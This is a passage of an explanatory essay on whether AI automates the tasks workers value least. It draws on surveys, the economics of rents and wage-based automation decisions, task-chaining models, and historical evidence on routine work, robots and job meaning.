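# Whether AI automates the tasks people value least

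## What the claim says, and four meanings of "value"

Many technology companies, employers and workers expect artificial intelligence to take over the dull, routine parts of people's jobs first, and expect people to spend the time they save on work that matters more. This claim is narrower than the forecast that machines will replace workers, because it concerns the order in which AI takes over tasks, with the least valuable going first and the most valuable last or never. Whether it is right depends a good deal on what "value" means and who is judging it.

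### The promise and the complaint

People mostly hear the claim as a promise from an employer or a software seller. In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told his staff in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy on generative AI* that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would help them "focus less on rote work and more on thinking strategically". In the World Economic Forum's *AI at work* (2026), the technology executive Hala Zeine looked forward to AI that takes on "repetitive but necessary tasks" and leaves people free for meaningful work. The Forum's earlier article *How AI agents are revolutionizing administration for businesses* (2025) applies the claim to office administration, where agents take on the "invisible but essential tasks" and skilled workers turn to decisions and strategy. In October 2026 Oracle's co-CEO, Mike Sicilia, was still promising that AI would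 "give people more time to be human", as Hale (2026) reported in *Oracle co-CEO Mike Sicilia questions whether all of today's work will be...*.

Microsoft, which sells an AI assistant called Copilot, surveyed 20,000 people in ten countries who use AI at work. In its *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), 66% of them said AI had let them spend more time on high-value work. Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that in a Stanford survey of 1,500 US workers, 69.4% welcomed automation that would free up time for higher-value work, while 46.6% welcomed less repetition.

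The best-known complaint came from Joanna Maciejewska, an author of science fiction and fantasy. On March 29, 2024, she posted on X that the push for AI was going in the wrong direction. She wanted AI to do her laundry and dishes so that she could do art and writing, but she saw the reverse happening. The post drew nearly 3 million views in under a week, according to Upworthy's *Author explains why AI should do mundane jobs instead of art*. The day after posting, Maciejewska explained that she was not asking for a laundry robot. She wished that AI would take away "those tasks we hate", such as doing taxes, and leave alone the things people love.

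So Maciejewska agrees with the executives about which tasks AI ought to take, but disagrees about which tasks it is taking. One reply to her post said that art and writing just happen to be much easier for AI than washing dishes. That is a claim about what AI can do, and it could be true regardless of what people want.

### Tasks, jobs and what AI does to them

A task is one piece of work within a job, such as recording a patient's vital signs. Someone can like a job but hate a third of its tasks, so the claim makes most sense at the level of tasks. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) object that research on AI and meaningful work has typically compared whole occupations, and so has missed how much the experience of meaning varies within an occupation.

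Most researchers who study tasks take their list of tasks from O\*NET, a public database of US occupations that the Department of Labor sponsors. It has full data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements, which its staff group into about 2,000 detailed work activities and then into 41 general ones, according to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*. The August 2026 release updated 218 occupations, mostly with data from people who hold the jobs and from occupational experts, according to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026). These workers and experts rate each task for importance, relevance and frequency. None of the three ratings measures whether anybody enjoys the task or would miss it, so researchers have to ask people that separately.

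Automation means that a machine does a task with little or no human involvement, as when a bedside monitor sends a patient's pulse straight to the hospital's records. Augmentation means that a person still does the task with a machine's help, as when software flags an odd blood result and a nurse decides what it means. The line between them isn't always clear. An author who corrects a machine's draft is still, in some sense, writing with help, though she may have lost the part of writing she cared about.

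The difference affects how to read much of the evidence. Microsoft's researchers analyzed more than 100,000 workplace chats with Copilot and found that 49% supported analysis, problem-solving, evaluation and creative thinking, which Microsoft calls high-value work. This is strong evidence against the claim if it means that AI will stay away from valuable tasks. But the finding is compatible with a claim that AI will not *take over* those tasks, since a person who asks for help with an analysis may still do the analysis themselves.

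Exposure is an estimate of whether AI could do a task or greatly speed it up. Researchers usually estimate it by reading task descriptions from O\*NET and judging how much a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would cut the time each task takes. A person may still be doing a high-scoring task years later because the software is expensive, the law forbids automating it, or nobody has got round to it.

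### One nurse's tasks, valued four ways

Value to the worker is the enjoyment, meaning, pride or status a person gets from doing a task. Value to the employer is what the task adds to revenue, compared with the cost of doing it. Value to the customer is what buyers will pay for the result, including any extra they will pay to have a person do it. Value to society is what the task contributes to others, whether or not anyone pays for it.

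The executives promise to automate work they call "repetitive but necessary" or "invisible but essential". Such work has little value to the person doing it but a lot to the business, so it is low-value in only one of the four senses.

In a survey of 202 workers by Ghia and colleagues, one nurse gave a high rating for purpose to ordering, interpreting and evaluating diagnostic tests, and a lower one to recording patients' medical information and vital signs. Both are ordinary parts of the work. O\*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search* lists the recording task in its official entry for registered nurses, alongside giving medications and watching for side effects. If "value" means value to the worker, then for this nurse AI should automate the recording rather than the diagnostic work.

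Ghia and colleagues warn that a task which feels disconnected from any meaningful outcome may still serve compliance or accountability. Medical records serve both, and hospitals can also use them to check their own care. Redfern, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs monitoring*, used electronic records from 32 wards to study whether staff took vital signs on schedule, whereas most earlier studies had relied on nurses' own accounts of late or missed care. The hospital badly needs the record, but that doesn't mean a nurse has to make it. "Low-value work" can mean that the result is worth little, or that a skilled person's time is worth more elsewhere. Only the second meaning is plausible for recording vital signs.

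Value to the customer is the hardest of the four to determine here, because patients rarely buy a nurse's tasks one at a time, and an insurer or the state often pays for the whole stay. A rough test is whether patients would pay extra for a human to do the task. Many would presumably pay for someone to explain a worrying test result, but few would pay for someone to write down a number. However, taking vital signs also brings a nurse to the bedside several times a day, and a patient who is alone might value those visits more than any laboratory work.

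The records' value to patients is clearer. Redfern and colleagues describe monitoring vital signs as a key part of nursing and say that omissions and delays in care can have serious effects. Researchers at Columbia University built a warning system called CONCERN that calculates an hourly risk score from how often and when nurses assess a patient. It uses this pattern because nurses notice small changes early and start checking more often, even when the concern they write down brings no immediate response, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. In a randomized trial at several hospitals, patients whose care teams saw the scores had a 35.6% lower risk of death than patients under usual care, and their stays were 11.2% shorter, according to Columbia DBMI's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*.

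That trial tested the software, and nurses kept records for both groups of patients, so the drop in deaths does not measure the value of recording itself. It does show that the traces nurses leave while doing a task that the nurse in the survey rated as less meaningful can hold information of great value to other people. The useful signal is a nurse's decision to go and look. A sensor that took readings every ten minutes would produce far more data but would erase that signal unless the designers found a substitute.

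The four values can also differ in the opposite direction. Maciejewska values her writing highly, but a company that needs ten thousand product descriptions may place very little value on any particular sentence. Jassy told his staff that nearly half a million of Amazon's independent sellers were already using AI to create and improve product pages. AI might well be starting with the writing employers value least, and a writer who loved that work could still lose it.

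Workers also disagree with each other about which tasks they value. In *Why I Don't Want AI to Do My Chores*, a reply to Maciejewska's post, the essayist Alberto Romero (2025) argued that there is a "hidden joy" in chores for people who stop seeing them as chores, because they are the most common way a person gets to act on the world. Few people may feel this way about the dishes. But a ranking of tasks by value to the worker is always an average over workers, so automating the lowest-ranked tasks will take away something that some workers liked.

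### Four statements to test

The promise to "free up time for high-value work" combines several factual claims. Each could be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Workers want AI to take their low-value tasks. Surveys bear on this, provided that the same people rate the same tasks both for meaning and for how much they would like to hand them over. The usual question asks how much a worker would want AI to do a task if it could do the task completely. That wording grants the capability in advance, so the answers are evidence about wishes and nothing else. They may also be wishes with something held back: 23% of the workers in the Stanford survey feared losing their jobs, and a person can dislike a task and still know that it pays the rent.

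2. AI is better at low-value tasks than at high-value ones. Here the evidence is tests of AI systems on real work, along with exposure estimates and the judgments of experts. Workers' opinions are a weak substitute. Ghia and colleagues asked people how much human involvement each task would need, and they are careful to say that this captures perceived feasibility. Results of this kind also age fast, because the systems keep improving.

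3. Low-value tasks in fact go to AI first. Only records of use can settle this: logs of what people ask AI to do, or what firms have deployed, ideally followed over several years, since "first" is a word about time. Microsoft's chat figures come from a single week in February 2026 and from business customers in North America. A week's snapshot can show what people bring to a chatbot. It is silent on the order in which the tasks arrived there, and on whether anyone stopped doing them.

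4. The time that people save goes to better work. Testing this takes time diaries, workplace experiments or payroll data, and a decision about what "better" means. Microsoft's 66% is evidence of a sort, but it consists of AI users' own impressions, and everyone in the sample was employed or self-employed. Anyone whose job had disappeared was outside it.

That gap in the sample matters because saved time benefits workers only if they keep their jobs. Jassy told Amazon employees that their jobs would become more exciting, but in the same message he wrote that he expected the company's total corporate workforce to shrink over the next few years as AI made it more efficient. If AI saves a team of ten a fifth of its hours, the company can keep all ten and give them more interesting work, or keep eight doing roughly what they did before.

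### Who chooses

People decide which tasks to give AI, and they tend to follow their own idea of value. A nurse who could choose would probably give a chatbot the charting. Managers have budgets and targets to meet. Developers decide earlier, when they choose what to build and what to train their systems on, and they have reason to start with tasks that the technology does well and that many customers will pay for. Yijia Shao, who led the Stanford study, said that decisions about deploying AI at work are "often driven by what is technically feasible", although they affect workers most.

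In Microsoft's account of the companies furthest ahead with AI, employees use AI to extend what they can do, while leaders are "deciding what humans and AI do". Some software engineers at Amazon told the New York Times that pressure to use AI and meet higher output goals had made their jobs "more routine, less thoughtful" and much faster, according to CBS News's report on Jassy's message. We can't tell from these accounts how common the experience is. But what a manager gains by automating a task depends on wages, output and the price of the software. An engineer's enjoyment of the task affects that gain only if losing it makes her work worse or makes her leave.

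## Economic theory: which tasks it pays a firm to automate

If a machine can do a task as well as a person can, a firm will automate the task when the machine's cost per unit of output is below the worker's hourly wage divided by her output per hour. A clerk who earns $30 an hour and processes ten invoices in that time costs $3 an invoice, so software is worth buying if it handles an invoice for less than $3.

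The machine's cost includes everything the firm spends to get usable work from it, such as setup and the time someone spends checking the output. If customers would pay less without a person on the job, the lost revenue is also a cost of the machine.

This rule doesn't depend on how important the task is, because the firm gets the same output whether a person or a machine does it. If firms do automate low-value tasks first, the reason must be wages, how fast people work or what the machine costs. Much of the economics on this question is about wages.

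### Bad work, good work and good pay

Economists expect wages to reflect how pleasant work is. If two jobs need the same skills but one is dull or dangerous, employers have to pay more to fill that one. This extra pay is called a compensating differential, as is the pay cut people accept for work they enjoy. Higher wages make a task more profitable to automate, so firms should first automate the tasks people dislike. This is probably the best economic argument that AI automates the tasks people value least, because it doesn't depend on employers' goodwill.

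But wages can be high for other reasons. A rent is the part of a wage above what the worker could get elsewhere, after allowing for unpleasant conditions and scarce skills. Workers may earn rents because a union bargained for them, because licensing rules keep competitors out, or because the employer pays extra to discourage slacking. Rents also give the firm more reason to automate a task, since they make the worker more expensive, but in this case the worker loses extra pay she wanted to keep.

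Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale combine both effects in one formula in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025). In their model, the wage for a task is *w* × *μ* × *ζ*, where *w* is what the worker would get in an ordinary job, *μ* is 1 if there is no rent and more if there is one, and *ζ* rises with the unpleasantness of the task. Dividing this wage by the worker's productivity gives the cost per unit, and the firm automates if a machine's cost per unit is the same or less.

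Suppose three people could each earn $30 an hour elsewhere, in work that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. One does a tedious task for $35, one does a pleasant task for $26, and one does an ordinary task for $40, which includes a $10 rent. A machine can do an hour's worth of any of these tasks for $33.

| Task | Wage | Firm's gain from a $33 machine | Society's gain from a $33 machine | Firm's gain from a $20 machine | Society's gain from a $20 machine |
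|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tedious | $35 | $2 | $2 | $15 | $15 |
| Pleasant | $26 | −$7 | −$7 | $6 | $6 |
| With a rent | $40 | $7 | −$3 | $20 | $10 |

When the machine costs $33, the firm automates the tedious task and the task with a rent, and keeps a person on the pleasant one. The firm gains from automating the tedious task and the worker loses nothing, since her $5 premium only made up for the tedium. Automating the task with a rent saves the firm $7, but the worker goes back to earning $30 and loses $10, so together they are $3 worse off. The loss arises because a $33 machine replaces a person whose work elsewhere is worth $30.

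As the machine's price falls, the firm first automates the task with the rent (below $40), then the tedious one (below $35), and finally the pleasant one (below $26), so at $20 it automates all three. Workers' dislike of a task affects the order, but a rent can outweigh it. If the pleasant task also carried a $10 rent, it would cost the firm $36 an hour, and the firm would automate it before the tedious one.

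A worker who loses the pleasant task to AI that costs $20 may be no worse off. Her next job pays $4 more, so she breaks even if she valued the enjoyment at $4. This is the case for a worker who was only just willing to do the task for $26. Someone who loves the work and would have done it for $15 ends up $11 worse off, which is more than the $6 the firm saves. Wages reflect how the least enthusiastic person a firm needs to hire feels about a task, and reveal little about how much the most enthusiastic one values it.

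### Evidence that firms automate well-paid jobs first

Acemoglu and Restrepo generalize the result in the example. They prove that, under certain conditions, the tasks firms choose to automate pay workers higher rents than those workers' tasks do overall.

The main condition is that new technology is neutral with respect to rents. The tasks that machines have just become able to do must have the same distribution of rents as all the group's tasks, and those rents must be unrelated to how productive people or machines are at the tasks. Automation must also be profitable for some of these tasks but not all, so that firms have a choice. The result can still hold if new technology applies slightly more to low-rent tasks, but not if this bias is too strong. Whether AI meets the condition is an open question, because the tasks it does well may not pay typical rents.

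Acemoglu and Restrepo also assume that rents are rigid, which affects whether automation is wasteful. In the example, the worker on $40 would rather take $32 than lose the task, and the firm would rather pay her $32 than buy the $33 machine. If they could agree on $32, the waste would disappear. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that this happens in some models of bargaining, but argue that national union contracts, licensing rules and employers' own reasons for paying above the market often prevent such deals.

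An earlier slide version of the work, Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2023), gives a historical example that draws on the economist Samuel Bowles. Around 1870, specialized tinsmiths sealed the cans in canneries and had a lot of bargaining power. James Cox developed a mechanical capper partly to get around them, and non-union workers could run it. It replaced some of the tinsmiths even though it was less productive.

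Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for the same pattern across the whole US economy by comparing 500 groups of workers between 1980 and 2016, defined by education, age, gender, race or ethnicity, and whether they were born in the country. They estimated how far robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery had cut labor's share of income in each of 49 industries, then divided those losses among the groups according to which ones worked in each industry and did its routine jobs. This gave them an estimate of the share of its tasks that each group had lost to automation. Groups with postgraduate degrees lost few tasks, while those in the middle and lower middle of the wage distribution lost 15–20%.

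Groups that lost ten percentage points more of their tasks to automation saw their average wages fall by about 20% relative to other groups, after controls for education, gender and changes in the mix of industries. Some of this would happen without rents, because automation reduces demand for a group's work. To separate out the rents, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared wage changes within each group. For every ten points of lost tasks, wages fell by about 16% in the lower part of a group's distribution, but by 25–30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. They take the fall at the bottom to be the ordinary effect of lower demand, and the extra fall higher up to be lost rents.

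The other approach was to measure directly whether workers had moved out of jobs with high rents. One measure is how often people quit. If a job pays more only because it is unpleasant, people have no special reason to stay, but if it pays a rent, they do. Groups more exposed to automation moved toward jobs that people quit more often. The different measures put the rent in automated jobs at 19% to 45% of what workers could have earned elsewhere, with a central estimate of 35%.

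From these results, they estimate that automation accounts for 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980. Lost rents account for 10 of those 52 percentage points. Automation's cost savings would have raised total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labor and capital, by 3% over the period, but the waste from replacing workers who earned rents offset 60–90% of that gain. *Study* (Dizikes 2026), an MIT News article about the paper, gives the example of call-center technology that makes a business less productive but more profitable by cutting the wage bill.

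### How much to trust the estimates

The estimates compare groups that were more and less exposed to automation, so they are right only if nothing else that the controls miss pushed down the exposed groups' wages over the same decades. Import competition is an obvious worry, since it also took well-paid factory jobs from workers without degrees. The baseline controls include each group's share of manufacturing employment in 1980, which should pick up much of this, but they include no direct measure of imports or of the decline of unions. Weaker unions could have lowered wages at the top of a group without any automation. That wouldn't explain why workers moved to different jobs, though, so the evidence from quits somewhat weakens this objection.

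The measure of lost tasks also assumes that firms automated only routine work, and did so at the same rate for every group of workers within an industry. These assumptions seem reasonable for welding robots and payroll software but would fit AI poorly, so the US record is better evidence of how firms choose which tasks to automate than of which tasks are now at risk.

The productivity figures are less certain than the inequality figures. Acemoglu and Restrepo lacked data on most technologies' cost savings, so they applied an estimate for industrial robots, about 30%, to all of them. If the true figure were 60%, the gains would roughly double and the lost rents would offset a little under half of them. The 60–90% range for that offset comes from varying the assumed rent from 20% to 35%. The 2023 slides used a 50% rent and reported that automation had lowered productivity by 0.7% over the period.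 Automation's estimated share of the change in the wage structure moved much less between the two versions, from 60% to 52%.

A high wage might also be compensation for bad work, so Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted wages using a 1977 survey that asked workers about their conditions, including whether they found their work meaningful and important. In the comparison of wages within groups, this reduced the estimated rent from 37% to 28%, so most of the extra pay seems not to have been compensation. The survey answers also explained only 9% of the variation in the wage differences that Acemoglu and Restrepo had used to measure rents across industries. This weakens the claim, because if wages hardly reflect how good the work is, they can't do much to steer firms toward automating the tasks people dislike. However, the survey measure is crude because it averages over everyone in an industry, from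 production workers to office staff.

The evidence suggests that US firms tended to automate jobs that people wanted to keep, though not necessarily the tasks they most enjoyed. A welder, for example, can be bored by welding and still be desperate to keep the wage.

### One wage for a whole job

So far, each task has had its own wage, but in most real jobs a worker earns the same hourly wage whatever task she is doing. A nurse earns as much for an hour of charting as for an hour of interpreting test results, whichever she prefers. The model of AI at work in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) likewise has the firm pay a worker one hourly wage for all her tasks.

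This seems to me the most serious problem with the argument from wages. Suppose the nurse earns $40 an hour and spends one hour of each shift on charting, which she dislikes, and another on test results, which she likes. Software could do the hour of charting for $12 and the hour of test results for $8, saving the hospital $28 and $32 respectively. If the hospital can afford only one new system this year, it will automate the test results, because that saves more and her preference has no price to include in the calculation.

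A worker's preferences can affect the hospital's choice if she might leave. If losing the work with the test results makes the job worse, and the hospital has to pay her $1 an hour more to keep her, the saving from automating that work falls by $8 a shift, from $32 to $24. The charting software is then the better buy.

But this happens only if the hospital foresees that nurses will mind and the nurses have somewhere better to go. If every hospital buys the same system, the nurses may have nowhere better to go, and then no hospital has to pay the extra dollar. Managers may also fail to connect a resignation in the spring with software they bought the previous fall. The economist Joshua Gans has modeled the loss of meaning.

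Compensating differentials are therefore more useful for predicting which jobs firms will automate than which tasks within a job. The promise that AI will take the rote part of everyone's work and leave the rest is about tasks within jobs, and wages give firms almost no guidance on which of those tasks to automate.

### Work that is too cheap to automate

Low wages can also discourage firms from automating work that hardly anyone enjoys. If a cleaner earns $15 an hour and a machine costs $20 to do the same work, the firm will keep the cleaner. Workers with alternatives can insist on extra pay for unpleasant work, which economists call a compensating differential. Workers with few alternatives can't, so their wages for tedious tasks stay low and employers have less reason to buy a machine.

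Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026) use this idea in *Automation and Polarization* to help explain why automation in recent decades has affected middle-paid work most. They argue that low-paid work was automated less partly because its wages were low. They accept that the more familiar explanation also matters: middle-paid work was routine and therefore easy to automate, while cleaning a room or caring for a child takes skills that nobody knows how to write down as instructions.

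In their model, tasks run from simple to complex, and less skilled workers do the simpler ones. By the cost rule, the simplest task stays with people if the lowest-paid worker's wage per unit of output is below the machine's cost per unit. If that condition holds, and the most skilled workers also keep an advantage in the most complex tasks, machines take over tasks in the middle, where workers are expensive enough to replace and machines can still do the work.

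In the model, low wages protect the simplest tasks from automation, so a high enough minimum wage or a shortage of less skilled workers makes them worth automating. Acemoglu and Loebbing cite the end of the US Bracero program, which had brought in Mexican farmworkers. About half a million workers were shut out, and farms replaced them with machinery. This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants tedious work to pay more and people to do less of it, because higher pay may reduce the work people do by putting them out of a job.

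The protection doesn't last if machines keep getting cheaper. Capital eventually costs less than even the lowest-paid workers, and automation spreads down to the simplest tasks. From then on, each further improvement hurts the lowest-skilled workers most. Restrepo separately models what work would remain for people in the long run.

Acemoglu and Loebbing also simulated the effect of AI, which they modeled as an improvement in what machines can do outside the tasks they have already taken over. They set the size of the improvement so that output rose as much as it would from another 79% fall in the cost of capital, which matches the fall between 1980 and 2016. Inequality rose more than it did when capital only got cheaper. Low-skilled workers did worse, and the highest-skilled continued to gain.

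I would be cautious about that last result, because it assumes that the most skilled workers' advantage over machines is greatest in the most complex tasks. That assumption fits the machines of 1980–2016, the period the model is set up to match. It's much less clear that it fits AI, which people already use for analysis and problem-solving. In the same model, if machines have their greatest advantage in complex tasks, automation eventually takes over the most complex tasks and leaves the simpler ones to people.

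### Tasks that go because their neighbors do

The cost rule treats each task separately, but most work is a sequence of steps, and the cheapest way to do one step may depend on whether a person or an AI does the next. Demirer and colleagues describe a data scientist whose job has five steps: defining a business question, finding the data, building an analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. She could do the analysis herself and ask an AI to draft the report. Or she could ask the AI to find the data, run the analysis and write the report in one go, and check only the report. They call the second arrangement a chain.

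If AI does three steps separately, a person has to give instructions and check the results three times. If AI does them as a chain, she does this only once, which saves time. But the final result is only good if every step succeeds. In the model, the expected time for a chain is the time it takes to manage one attempt, divided by the probability that all its steps succeed.

A step can therefore go to AI even if a person would do it faster. Suppose a job has three consecutive steps, and each takes ten minutes to instruct and check if AI does it separately. The first and third would each take a person 50 minutes, and AI always gets them right. The middle one would take a person nine minutes, and AI gets it right 95% of the time. If the steps are assigned separately, the person should keep the middle one, and the job takes 10 + 9 + 10 = 29 minutes. But if AI does all three in a chain, the person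 instructs and checks only once per attempt, and the expected time is 10 ÷ 0.95, or about 10.5 minutes. Because doing the middle step herself would interrupt the chain, the person loses it even if it was her favorite part of the job.

Two jobs with the same exposure to AI can end up with different amounts of automation if their steps come in a different order. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, AI is reliable at half the steps in a job and fails nine times in ten at the rest. Each step takes five units of time by hand, or one unit to manage an attempt by AI. If ten steps alternate between easy and hard, the best division of work between the worker and AI takes 30 units. If all the easy steps come first, AI can do them in a single chain that takes one unit to manage, and the total falls to 26.

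They looked for this in data on occupations, combining O\*NET's task lists with ratings of AI exposure and records of what people use Anthropic's AI for. The steps that people gave to AI tended to be next to each other. People gave AI fewer of the steps in occupations whose exposed steps were scattered than in occupations with the same share of exposed steps grouped together. When similar steps appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the neighboring steps.

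All three results fit the theory, but I don't think they settle whether it is right. A language model put each occupation's tasks in order, so the sequences are plausible guesses, and O\*NET tasks often don't happen in a fixed order. A nurse, for example, starts watching for side effects before she has finished giving medications. Some occupations may also use AI more for all their tasks, which would lead to AI use in neighboring steps even if chains had no effect.

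If the theory is right, people may lose rewarding parts of their work. A firm that wants the savings from having AI do a chain of steps has a reason to automate an interesting step that sits between two dull ones. People can also be left with dull work. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer prepares in one block, so AI can research the topic, draft the slides and come up with examples before she checks anything. A tutor does the same kinds of preparation between questions to a student, so each handover to AI saves her less. Demirer and colleagues suggest that AI may instead take over both the preparation and the conversation with the student at the same time, once systems are good enough to do every step.

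## What earlier machines took over, at work and at home

Wages give a firm little reason to automate the tasks its workers dislike first. Earlier machines may have taken over the dull work first anyway, because it was often all they could do. For most of the history of automation, a machine could perform a task only after someone had reduced it to a fixed procedure, and people tend to find such tasks monotonous.

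### Work that follows rules

The standard account of what computers replaced is *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). In it, a task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Examples are checking the temperature of steel on a finishing line and fitting windshields to cars in a factory. Machines followed programmed instructions before electronics, as when the Jacquard loom of 1801 wove patterns from punched cards. One surviving program for the loom uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of Jacquard.

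Much of what people find easy is not routine in this sense. Autor and colleagues cite driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled check. Most adults can do both, but nobody could write down exactly how, so programmers had no rules to give the computer. The same obstacle kept computers from taking over analysis, persuasion and management. Computers instead helped people with that work, for example by letting lawyers search more thoroughly in their research.

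Whether a task counts as routine depends on what a machine can do, not on how people feel about the work. Cleaning hotel rooms may be tedious, but it isn't routine, because every guest leaves a different mess. Balancing a ledger is routine, though some bookkeepers enjoy it.

To test their account, Autor and colleagues used the Dictionary of Occupational Titles to measure what people did at work before computers arrived. Department of Labor examiners had observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations for it. Autor and colleagues treated the rating for finger dexterity as a sign of routine manual work, and the rating for having to keep to set limits, tolerances or standards as a sign of routine mental work. They then combined the ratings with census data and employment surveys covering 140 industries from 1960 to 1998.

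Industries that did more routine work in 1960 later used computers more. Each additional ten percentage points in an industry's 1960 share of routine tasks predicted about 13 points more on-the-job computer use by 1997. But the 1960 share explains only about 10% of the variation in computer adoption.

The mix of work changed as well. Autor and colleagues scored each kind of task so that the average in 1960 was 50. Between 1970 and 1998, routine mental work fell by 8.7 points and routine manual work by 4.3, while analytical work rose by 6.8 points and work directing or dealing with people rose by 11.5. Both kinds of routine work had grown in the 1960s. The shift was concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest, and it appeared among workers at every level of education, so a better-educated workforce can't be the main explanation.

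The automation of routine work doesn't imply that employers thought it unimportant. In the model, cheaper computers increase the total amount of routine work done in the economy, and machines do all of the additional work. A bank with computers, for example, can keep far more records than its clerks did. The bank's demand for records was already high, and computers made them cheaper to produce.

### Whether people disliked routine work

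Some evidence suggests that earlier machines were best at the jobs people liked least. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) summarizes a study by Gorny and Woodard, who used data from the US and Europe and found lower job satisfaction in occupations that computer-controlled equipment could more easily automate. They traced the difference to monotony and a lack of meaning, and found that fear of replacement did not explain it. Because the study compares whole occupations, it can't show which tasks within a job people minded.

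*The Changing (Dis-)Utility of Work* (Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl, 2018) examines how people feel while working, using the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for every minute of a day. In 2010, 2012 and 2013, the survey also asked them to rate three randomly chosen activities from 0 to 6 for happiness, sadness, stress, tiredness, pain and meaning. The paper averages the ratings of paid work in 12 broad groups of occupations and applies those averages to the mix of occupations in each census since 1950, to estimate how work would have felt if each occupation had always felt as it does now.

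By this measure, work became less painful and less tiring for both men and women. Women also moved into occupations that people found happier and more meaningful, while men moved into work that was more stressful, less happy and less meaningful. This is partly because the share of people who operate machines or assemble products fell for both sexes. Women in those jobs reported below-average happiness and meaning, while men reported above-average happiness and meaning and below-average stress, so the decline raised average happiness and meaning for women and lowered them for men.

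These results are fragile. The changes are small, and the overall average for meaning stayed between 4.3 and 4.5 throughout. As a check, Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl compared each person's feelings at work with their feelings during other activities. In that comparison, women's factory jobs ranked among the highest on happiness instead of among the lowest. Men's work became more meaningful after 1950 instead of less, which makes the figures for meaning hard to rely on.

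Using them to judge automation raises another problem, because the men who operated machines in 2012 held the jobs that had survived several decades of it. If firms had already automated away the most mind-numbing machine work, the remaining jobs would look better than the ones that disappeared. Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl also measured the effect of every change in the mix of occupations, including those due to imports and to the opening of professions to women. The decline in pain and tiredness is easier to believe, partly because it is what one would expect when work moves from fields and factories to offices.

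### What robots did to the jobs that remained

Industrial robots allow a more direct test, since researchers can count them. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) estimated how exposed different parts of the US were to robots, based on the industries that employed people there. The researchers' Brookings article, *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution*, reports that an area with 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers between 2005 and 2011. In Germany, where the researchers could follow the same people over time, a similar increase in exposure reduced the physical intensity of jobs by 4% and disability by 5%.

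According to VoxDev's *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (2025), workplace accidents and deaths fell more between 2013 and 2019 in Chinese cities with more exposure to robots. The research suggests that most of the improvement came from safer work within the same occupations. Reduced employment, which lowers injuries by leaving fewer people at work, accounted for less than 2% of the effect. The researchers credit robots with a 68.5% reduction in accidents, which seems a lot to attribute to one technology, but the direction agrees with the US and German results.

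So robots did take over work that was bad for people, and often left them with the rest of the job. If workers valued tasks only for being free of pain and danger, the claim that machines take low-value tasks first would have held up well. But in the US, the same increase in robots was associated with 10.5% more deaths from drugs and alcohol and 14.9% more days of poor mental health. Gihleb and colleagues found no such effect in Germany, and suggest this may be because robots there did not cause disruptive job losses.

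Removing a bad task can also make the remaining ones worse. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) studied warehouses in which robots had taken over the heavy lifting and long walks. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, were 40% less common in robotic warehouses, but less severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain, were 77% more common. The researchers attribute at least part of the increase to a faster pace of work.

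George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes research that included reading thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People who worked alongside robots called the job less exhausting than in older warehouses. But some had to pick items two to three times as fast, and the work was so repetitive that they burned out or "zoned out". Walking between shelves was tiring, but it had also broken up the picking. A worker who ranked her tasks one at a time might have ranked walking last without realizing that it made the picking more bearable.

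Nikolova and colleagues tested whether robots made work less meaningful across 20 European countries and 14 industries. They matched surveys of workers from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with changes in the number of robots per 10,000 workers. An industry in trouble might buy robots and also become a worse place to work, which would make it look as if the robots had caused the decline. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each industry's robot adoption from the same industry's adoption in other countries.

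They estimate that doubling an industry's robot adoption lowers the meaning workers find in their jobs by 0.9% and their autonomy, or say over how they work, by 1%. The 0.9% drop is about a twentieth of a standard deviation on their scale, so few people would notice it. They argue that the effect adds up, and that meaning would fall by 6.8% if the food industry adopted robots as heavily as car makers do. That figure is probably too high. Their measure of robot adoption counts each doubling about equally, and going from the food industry's 74 robots per 10,000 workers to the car makers' 629 is only about three doublings, so the fall would be closer to 3%.

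Robots mostly take over repetitive handling, so even a small fall in meaning and autonomy is a problem for the idea that they free people for better work. Only people with repetitive tasks lost autonomy, and working with a computer offset that loss. Meaning fell by similar amounts whatever tasks people did. But the data don't show which workers worked with robots, and they exclude anyone who had lost a job to one. In the 2021 survey, robots were associated with more autonomy, perhaps because people had adapted or because that survey included far more graduates.

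Averages like these can hide very different experiences. Nikolova and colleagues describe an earlier case study of a hospital pharmacy that installed a robot to store and dispense drugs. Pharmacists got medicines faster and had more time to advise patients. Their assistants had previously found and fetched the drugs, which took some knowledge of where everything belonged. Now they loaded boxes into the robot, which assigned the storage places automatically. The technicians had done much the same work as the assistants, but they gained standing because only they were allowed to fix the robot when it jammed. The pharmacists may have placed little value on the task of fetching drugs, but it was the skilled part of the assistants' work.

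### Machines people choose for themselves

At home, the person who chooses the machine is usually the one whose work it replaces, and she also eats the meal or wears the shirt. If people automate the tasks they value least, that should be easiest to see at home.

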